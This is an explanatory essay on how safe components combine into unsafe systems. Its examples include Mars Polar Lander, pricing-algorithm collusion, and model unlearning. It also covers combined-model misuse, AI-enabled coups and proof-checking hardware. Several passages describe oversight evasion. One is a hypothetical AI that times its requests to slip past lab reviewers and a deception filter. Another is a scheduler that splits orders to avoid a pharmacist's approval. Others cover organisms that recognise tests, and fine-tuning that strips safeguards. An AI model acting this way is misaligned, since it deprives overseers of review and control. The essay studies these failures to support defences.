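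Spera says better component design can't repair this failure, which is true if engineers only check components separately. But the paper also provides a quick method for calculating the closure of all the modules' capabilities together, and engineers who use it will find f if they already know the rule that leads to it. They may not know that rule, because nobody has a complete list of what people can do by combining information about a hospital.

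*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof by contradiction that no list of approved agents can separate safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a system is safe exactly when all of its agents are on the list. If agent A is safe with agent D, and agent C is safe with agent B, then all four must be on it. A system of A and B would then be approved even if A is unsafe with B. Pharmacists keep tables of drug interactions for the same reason, since a list of approved drugs can't show which pairs are dangerous. The paper adds that a monitor with access to every agent's context could help, but agents may belong to different parties with their own safety checks.

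Less is known about how often this happens in deployed AI. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reviews research on the harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and memory. It compares the problem to software patches that pass their own tests and then interfere with one another. Most studies examine risks within one component of the harness and don't cover interactions between different kinds of component as developers change them.

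### A lander that probably switched off its own engines

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, when it was due to land. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) considers many possible causes of the loss. The most probable, according to the investigators' testimony in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, is that the sensors produced false touchdown signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the lander shut off its engines too early. No flight data confirm this explanation, so other causes remain possible.

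Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, uses the lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The sensors reacted to the movement of the legs as such sensors can be expected to, and the software responded to a touchdown signal as its requirements specified, but the interaction between them caused the accident.

One could also describe the failure as a software fault. Spaceflight Now reported that Thomas Young, who led the independent assessment, said the software's designers should have prevented false signals from stopping the engines. But if the written requirements didn't mention false signals, software proved to meet them could still have crashed the lander.

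Testing the parts together could have exposed the fault. Lockheed Martin ran a full test of the landing gear before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly and produced no signals. The engineers corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. In later tests of a similar lander, the sensors gave false signals in four of five trials.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Modules can also affect one another when they belong to competitors. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run value of charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the set of prices that the sellers charged recently. After each round, a program updates one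 entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the program has just made, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest estimate in that situation. The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the entry, and δ sets how much future profits count. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one.

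People can read every rule and every number in such a program. The programs had no instructions to collude, no knowledge of the market and no way to communicate except through their prices. Yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level, though usually somewhat below what a monopoly would charge. If one program cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

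This punishment works because it makes undercutting less profitable than keeping the price high. Suppose a seller earns 10 a week while both prices are high. If it undercuts its rival, it earns 15 in the first week and 6 in each of the next four, for a total of 39 over five weeks. Keeping the price high would have earned it 50. Each program is increasing its own profit, as its owner specified, and customers pay higher prices as a result.

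Calvano and colleagues found less collusion with more sellers, but substantial collusion even with three or four. They caution that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. Other findings also limit what the experiment shows about real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites evidence that Q-learning programs don't collude if they try random prices often enough, and says there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in pricing.

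High prices have also appeared outside this experiment. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes experiments in which language models reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes to their instructions made a large difference. It also cites a study of German petrol stations, whose margins rose by 9 to 28% after they adopted algorithmic pricing. A study cited in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) found that pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station, which suggests that the software mainly weakened competition. The size of the threat in other markets is still disputed, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

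Either seller's engineers might inspect their program and miss the problem. They could see that it responds to a rival's low price by lowering its own, but ordinary competitors do that too. *Learning to Charge More* also describes high prices that persist without any punishment, which tests for punishment would miss. Understanding the learning rule helps someone who is free to change it. Programs that learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices close to monopoly levels, while programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned tend to price competitively. But a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to change the rule.

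### How harmless habits could combine into deception

The pricing programs punished price cuts although nobody had written a rule for punishment. Another alignment researcher argues that deception could arise inside a single AI system in a similar way, through a combination of useful habits of thought. This would not require the hidden goal involved in deceptive alignment. The researcher tells a deliberately fanciful story to show how it might happen:

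1. An AI is designing an artificial microbe and sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to shut down any thought that looks like the start of a deception.
2. The AI prepares an unusually long list of instructions, then simplifies its plan to look for flaws, a habit that has worked well before. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays. These happen because people review the instructions, but the AI avoids thinking about the review. It extrapolates from the trend and infers a small chance that the laboratory will stall for 200 years.
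3. It studies which instructions cause delays, and finds that unfamiliar ones do and that the operators seem to matter. Its next thought would be about how to avoid review, so its training blocks that thought.
4. A monitoring process notices that the reasoning has stalled. It tries another useful habit, which is to translate a problem into an abstract network and solve it there. The operators become points in the network, and their tendency to check carefully becomes a number.
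5. The search finds a solution: send a dozen small requests first, then send the long one on a particular weekday. The plan gets past the reviewers, and the block on deceptive thoughts never reacts, because it has never had to recognise deception in an abstract network.

The researcher's main point is that deceiving the operators would in fact help the AI finish its task. A system that is good at finding and using helpful facts may find this one in a form its developers didn't anticipate. The developers could extend the block to abstract networks, but that might damage the AI's ability to plan routes or play strategy games.

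A constructed system could do something similar without anything like a thought about deception. Suppose a pharmacist must approve every order above 50 doses. The hospital adds a scheduling module that looks up past delivery times and chooses the order sizes that arrive soonest. Its code doesn't mention the pharmacist. Small orders arrive sooner because nobody has to approve them, so when the planner requests 200 doses, the scheduler sends five orders of 40. This meets the scheduler's specification, but the pharmacist never sees the orders.

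An experiment with simulated organisms provides some evidence. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast the organisms replicated. After each mutation, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he made the test harder to recognise, they began to replicate faster at random, so some passed the test. Ofria eventually succeeded by monitoring replication in the main environment. The organisms had no thoughts, so deceptive behaviour doesn't require deceptive thinking. But this behaviour evolved through thousands of generations of selection, a process quite different from a planner combining modules.

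One reader of the story objected that its AI has a strong drive to finish its project but no comparable drive to be honest. An AI with both would use its intelligence to notice when a plan might mislead someone. The reply was that such an AI might also resist correction if its idea of honesty was slightly wrong. Another reader suggested a stronger filter that would translate every finished plan back into familiar terms, examine it from several angles, and penalise any search for loopholes, so that the AI could find one only by accident. This filter would still have to recognise deception in unfamiliar plans, which is what failed in the story.

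A third objection, the one that best suits constructed systems, is that deception is a relation between a system and a person, so a planner can treat a misled person as a bad outcome, just as it treats an empty shelf. The pharmacy's engineers could require that the pharmacist know the total size of every purchase, however the scheduler divides it. The five orders of 40 would break that rule. For this to work, the assistant's world model has to include what the pharmacist knows, and the engineers have to specify which facts matter.

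The engineers could also restrict which modules may pass problems to each other, and call for human review when a new combination suddenly makes a plan look much better. The researcher who told the story suggests similar precautions for any AI whose developers understand it well enough. These precautions would reduce the system's abilities, because solving unfamiliar problems often means combining familiar methods in a new way.

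Engineers could test this argument by building a small system with a filter against deceptive plans, giving it tasks where avoiding review helps it succeed, and adding new problem-solving modules one at a time. If the argument is right, misleading plans will return as the number of possible combinations grows, even though every module passes its own checks. If the system stayed honest while using modules that the filter's designers had never seen, that would count against the argument, though results from a small system might be weak evidence about a far more capable one.

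### Contracts between modules

Engineers use assume-guarantee contracts as a standard way to prevent faults where modules connect. The builders of each module write down what they assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs as long as those assumptions hold. Whoever joins the modules must then prove that each assumption follows from the guarantees of other modules or from known facts about the surroundings.

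| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Record of demand | Wards enter their requests correctly | Recorded demand equals the doses requested |
| Forecaster | Recorded demand equals the doses requested | The forecast equals last week's requests |
| Planner | The forecast equals last week's requests | The order is 10% above last week's requests |

If the wards never request more than 100 doses a week, these contracts prove that the planner never orders more than 110. If somebody stores past orders in the demand field, the record no longer meets its guarantee, and the proof fails before the assistant has ordered anything. The proof catches this mistake only because the contracts specify what the number means. If the builders had written "a whole number of doses" instead, the version with past orders would have passed too.

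Contracts need extra care when modules depend on each other in a loop. Suppose module A guarantees accurate weekly figures as long as module B's are accurate, and B guarantees the same about A. Both contracts hold even if both modules are always wrong. Engineers can avoid this by making each week's guarantee depend only on earlier weeks and checking the first week separately.

The method would have helped with the Mars Polar Lander if someone had written down that the sensors might give a signal when the legs unfolded. The engine software's assumption that a signal means touchdown would then have failed the check. The method would not have helped with the pricing programs, because rival sellers have no common engineer to write the contracts and competition law forbids them to agree on prices.

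Spera objects that neither component in the counterexample violates its guarantee. Engineers can address this by adding a requirement for the whole system, such as "no module can link a patient's name to an HIV drug", and checking it against all the modules together. They still have to think of the requirement, because contracts only expose conflicts between things that people have written down.

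### Building only from proven parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to preserve alignment while a system grows. Rice's theorem implies that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program behaves in some specified way, so no general test can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But builders can start with a few models that provably have the desired property and join them only by operations that provably preserve it. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all with that property.

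One layer of an ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so any finite stack of layers does too. Melo and colleagues add a filter to any model that always finishes. A judge function J(i, o) determines whether output o is acceptable for input i, and if it isn't, the system replaces it with one that passes. Checking every possible input in advance would be impractical, because a form with 100 characters of eight bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with 241 digits.

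Melo and colleagues point out that loops can break the guarantee that a system will stop. A language model that always finishes its answer can become part of an agent that keeps calling it and never stops. They propose a counter that forces the system to stop, or a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward.

Whether the judge stops the oversized orders caused by the pharmacy's faulty connection depends on which demand figures it uses. If it accepts any order up to 110% of recorded demand, it will accept every order as the weekly order climbs from 110 to 259 doses, because it checks one week at a time against a record that is wrong. A counter that stops the assistant after a year would be too late, since the weekly order would by then exceed 14,000 doses. If the judge had the wards' actual requests, it would reject the order for 121 doses in week two and replace it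 with one for 110.

The central claim is therefore correct, but "aligned" here means "acceptable to the judge". Melo and colleagues assume somebody has already written the judge function, and they agree that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. They also accept that guaranteed stopping only makes it possible to check alignment. Guaranteed stopping doesn't limit effects that continue after the program stops, such as a standing order that the supplier fills every week.

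The filter also needs an acceptable substitute output for every input. This is easy for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but harder when a pharmacy has ten doses for fifteen patients, because patients also die if the drug is withheld.

Builders who adopt this approach have to prove, for each property and each way of joining modules, that the joined system keeps the property. If every module always finishes, a stack of them will too, but a loop of them may not. Modules that each reveal no secrets, in the sense McCullough studied, may reveal some once joined, even by a simple connection. Such proofs would be useful because builders could reuse them whenever they joined modules in the same way.

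### People as part of the system

The hospital's staff, whom nobody has verified, also supply the assistant's inputs and act on its outputs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, and argues that safety is a property of the whole system of technology, people and organisations. It calls claims about a component's safety "merely technical artifice" when they are made without a context of use.

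Suppose the wards need 100 doses a week but a shortage limits the pharmacy to 80. Each ward receives 80% of what it requested, so the nurses ask for 25% more the following week to make up the difference. The total request rises to 125 doses, and 80 doses now cover only 64% of it, so the nurses ask for 156, then 195. Requests are now nearly double the 100 doses patients still need, even though the record of requests is accurate and the forecaster and planner satisfy their contracts.

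## Can people misuse a model that works exactly as built?

The nurses who inflate their requests are trying to look after their patients. Other people might use the same assistant to do harm on purpose, and a system that works perfectly would serve them better than a faulty one. Whether the hospital can stop them depends on how much of the system they control:

- *A user of the hosted system* can send requests and read the answers, while the program stays on the hospital's computers. For example, a member of staff might order a controlled painkiller in order to sell it.
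- *Someone who holds a copy* can run the program on their own computer and change any part of it. They may have stolen the copy, or the developer may have published it.
- *The developer or government in charge* sets the system's aims. The hospital's director, for example, could secretly tell the planner to serve patients of a favoured insurer first.

Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which doesn't cover the director's case. That case also differs from the committee's good-faith disagreement about the ten doses, because the director hides the rule from people who would object to it.

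### What each of them learns from the code

Reading a hosted model's code helps a user misuse it only if a safeguard has a weak spot. Suppose engineers prove that a hospital's planning model never releases more than 20 doses of a painkiller to a ward in one day without a pharmacist's signature. A thief who reads this rule learns the limit but can't get past it by rewording a request, because the proof covers every request.

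A check that judges from a request's wording whether the user means harm is much weaker than a limit on what the system can do. Nobody can prove that the check is always right, since a nurse treating an overdose and a person planning one might type the same question. Someone who knows how the check works can also look for requests that it misjudges. Builders of a constructed system can therefore protect it best where they can limit its actions instead of guessing at the user's intentions.

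The proof doesn't protect against someone who steals a copy of the program and deletes the limit, because the proof applies only to the program as the engineers wrote it.

The director chose what the code does and learns nothing new from reading it, so readable code matters here only if other people get to read it.

### Safeguards with labels on them

Barez and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability "inherently dual-use". If researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, attackers with access to the model can use that knowledge to avoid triggering the circuit. Methods that correct a model's false beliefs or suppress its harmful behaviour can also introduce such beliefs or behaviour.

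Safeguards are even easier to remove from a constructed model, because it comes with complete documentation. Someone with a copy of the pharmacy's assistant could find the limit on painkillers by its label and delete it in minutes. Proponents of constructability concede that a powerful system, however transparent, is still dangerous if its code leaks to people who would misuse it.

But people can remove safeguards from trained models too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In one of its tests, training on harmless encyclopedia text was enough. Labelling a safeguard therefore saves a thief some work, but the thief could probably have removed an unlabelled one too. The labels may help more with further changes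 to the model. Readable code shows where to change the objective and how to attach a new module, whereas someone altering a trained model has to retrain it and test the result.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to weigh the risk before publishing details of safety-critical mechanisms, and to help developers fix a flaw before describing it in public. They don't conclude that anyone should restrict interpretability research. Developers should use several unrelated safeguards and test them against attackers who are assumed to know all of them. Openness lets independent researchers check claims and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. This is a good argument for openness about a hosted system, because its operator can repair the flaws that outsiders report, but it is weaker for a published model, because repairs don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

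### Leaving an ability out

Someone who steals a system can delete its safeguards but can't use an ability it never had. Proponents of constructability imagine a household robot that can load the dishwasher but has no capacity to kill anyone, even if a neighbour tampers with its instructions. They would review the whole program before release, remove dangerous skills, and allow no learning afterwards.

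No one has yet tested this on a constructed model as capable as today's language models. The closest evidence comes from trained models whose developers removed one kind of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out texts on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter searches each document for listed terms. The strictest version discards every document that contains at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from the smaller final set. A milder version sends flagged documents in the final set to a second program, which restores those it classifies as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

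The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version that doesn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, they did as well as an unfiltered model.

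The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) over 10,000 training steps. The models resisted this retraining, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

This is impressive, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion the models were trained on. O'Brien and colleagues accept that it isn't very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They think a shortage of suitable text may be the larger obstacle, since the harmless texts and questions for WMDP cost over $200,000 to produce.

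The filtered models could also use knowledge supplied in the prompt. When the researchers included the summary of a relevant scientific paper, the models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, largely prevented this by training a model to scramble its own internal activity on a dangerous topic. No combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a text can also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little.

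Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning specific facts, but not from picking up attitudes such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while that willingness doesn't depend on any particular facts. Their own models were all small and text-only, with no training in following instructions, and the tests measured a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

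### Removing an ability after training

Filtering requires developers to sort all the training data before training begins. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to remove abilities from models that already have them. Existing "unlearning" methods mostly hide an ability, so it returns after a little retraining.

Lee and colleagues trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs in both languages. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so matching the outputs had not removed the ability. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

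Developers can therefore make a model suppress an ability and then distil it into a new one that starts from random weights, which also lowers the risk of subliminal learning. To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · random noise

The weights don't change if α is 0, and the model starts again from random weights if α and β are both 1. A larger α makes the ability harder to recover, but the repair takes more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% as much computing and needing labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

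Those results come from very small models that were made to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The method was also tried on Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, using the WMDP tests. It made dangerous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

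Both studies concern trained models. The builders of a constructed model can check whether any module or table contains a dangerous fact, so they don't have to guess which of several hundred million documents carry it or worry that an ability remains hidden. But a constructed system that can read and reason about supplied text would have the same weakness as the filtered models. Anyone with a copy could also see what inputs and outputs a missing part would need, which could make the part easier to replace, so leaving an ability out protects best when that ability is hard to build.

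### Abilities with good and bad uses

The pharmacy can't leave the table of drug interactions out of its interaction checker, because the checker wouldn't work without it. But a poisoner could use the same table to find out which pairs of drugs are dangerous.

The harmful uses of general abilities are even harder to separate from the helpful ones. A system that can find software faults helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, observe that a model that could only explain information well might still help someone prepare material for a less capable model to misuse. Planning is more general still, since almost any large project needs it. If builders removed every ability with a harmful use, the model could do very little.

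They can restrict access instead. The hosted assistant could answer questions only about drugs that a doctor has prescribed to a current patient, which would cover most of what staff need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the model lacks sensitive knowledge and the provider opens a separate database to trusted users. This depends on the provider keeping control of the database and judging correctly whom to trust. It offers no protection once someone has copied both the model and the database.

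### Safe models that are dangerous together

Jones and colleagues found that a person can combine several models to do harm even when each is safe on its own. Here the user combines the models, whereas the faults in joined modules came from the system's builders. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that often complies but lacks skill. The capable model did difficult work that was harmless in itself, and the weaker model used the results to do harm.

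One experiment measured how often models could write working code with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded alone.

| Weaker model | Best success rate alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

The size of the gain varies greatly. The evidence is limited because a language model wrote the 300 test cases, GPT-4 judged the results, and the models tested are more than two years old. Success generally rose when either model was better, so Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve. They add that for some tasks, tricking the capable model into dropping its safeguards might have worked better.

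A constructed model might be impossible to trick, but people could still misuse it by combining it with another system, because it wouldn't have to break any of its rules. Its engineers could trace every step from request to answer and find nothing wrong, since the harm happens afterwards, in the other system, which they don't run. A provider could look for suspicious patterns across a user's requests, but each request might be one that thousands of honest programmers also make.

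Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in combination with other models, and repeat the tests throughout its life, since every new release by anyone creates new combinations. This is a heavy demand on the maker of one model. It also conflicts with the idea that verification settles a system's safety permanently. The proof about the system remains valid, but the harm people can do with the system changes when someone else releases a new model.

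### When the builder is the one to fear

So far the developer has been trying to prevent harm. But a system that reliably obeys its builder is only as safe as the builder, and it could do far more damage than a biased pharmacy could. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson and colleagues, discusses how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country.

People who try to seize power have always needed many others to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay or warn the public. This protection would disappear if AI systems could do the same work and obeyed every order from the person in charge. One commenter on the coup analysis notes that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed power to that person, alignment would appear to be working.

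The same commenter thinks such a coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. Plotters using an ordinary trained model would therefore run a serious risk of losing power to it. Mechanistic construction is meant to remove hidden goals, so it would reduce this risk for plotters as well as for everyone else. If fear of losing control would have deterred some plotters, mechanistic construction would make a coup attempt more likely.

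Constructing a model this way could also make a plot easier to expose. A trained model could be secretly loyal to one person, a kind of backdoor that outsiders might never find. In a readable system, an inspector could look up whose orders the system follows and what it does when an order is illegal. The builders could build in a rule that it must refuse illegal orders, or that several independent officials must approve any change to its aims.

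These protections work only if somebody outside the group has the right to inspect the system and can confirm that the code they read is the code that runs. The hospital's director could show inspectors the approved planner and run a different one at night. The engineers proved that the planner never changes its allocation rule without the committee's authorisation, but the director controls the computers and can replace the whole program. A government that controls its own computers can do the same, and might also control the inspectors.

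### Computers that run only approved code

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful chips run a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the chip's safety specification. The machine's owner would no longer be free to choose which programs it runs. A thief could still delete the pharmacy's limit on painkillers, but the altered program would no longer have a valid proof, so the chip wouldn't run it. This solves the problem of the deleted safeguard because the chip enforces the rule outside the code that the thief can edit. They say that verified AI on such hardware can "eliminate misuse", whether a user reaches the AI over the internet or downloads it.

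They would use the same method to control physical actions. A *provable contract*, in their terms, is secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. The design software, the chips that run it, the factories that make the chips, the DNA synthesis machines and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they acted. Several independent checks are a better defence than one. They are also the best available reply to the problem of combined models, because the group would still have to get its design through a synthesis machine even if every model's output looked harmless.

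The reply is weaker when the harm needs no special equipment. Malicious software and false messages can spread through ordinary computers, and a weak model may run on hardware below the threshold for "powerful". The checks also depend on the specifications. Proving that a DNA machine makes nothing harmful requires specifying harm, with all the difficulties that involves.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that their plan requires a lot of cooperation. It needs global industry standards and laws requiring every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks. Society would have to agree on the safety standards, much as it does for medicines, though machines would enforce them automatically. They would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then move on to AI chips, the factories that make them and their supply chains.

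A medicines regulator can protect people in its own country even if other countries have no regulator, but hardware checks offer much less protection while some powerful chips lack them. In a hypothetical world with 10 million such chips, if 99% complied, the other 100,000 could run 100 copies of a dangerous system that needs 1,000 chips. The chips without checks would include those made before the law took effect and those from any country that refused to join. Governments would also have to watch for improvements that let a dangerous system run on fewer or weaker chips.

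The early steps are more realistic than the full plan because there are far fewer DNA synthesis companies and advanced chip factories than computers, and a check on a synthesis machine is useful even if no AI chip has one. But even a good lock depends on the people who operate it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". They offer this as a reason to secure critical systems with proofs, but a proof that the lock opened only for the right code would have been correct that whole time, even though the code was easy to guess.

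The plan also gives great power to whoever writes the standard, because if every powerful chip runs only approved code, the people who approve it decide what anyone can do with advanced AI. A government planning to abuse its power could exempt its own machines and use the checks to disarm its opponents. Tegmark and Omohundro would have secure hardware govern changes to the rules as well, for instance by enforcing a voting procedure. That could stop one official from rewriting the standard alone, but not a majority of the voters from doing so together. Someone must also choose the voters before the first chip is made.
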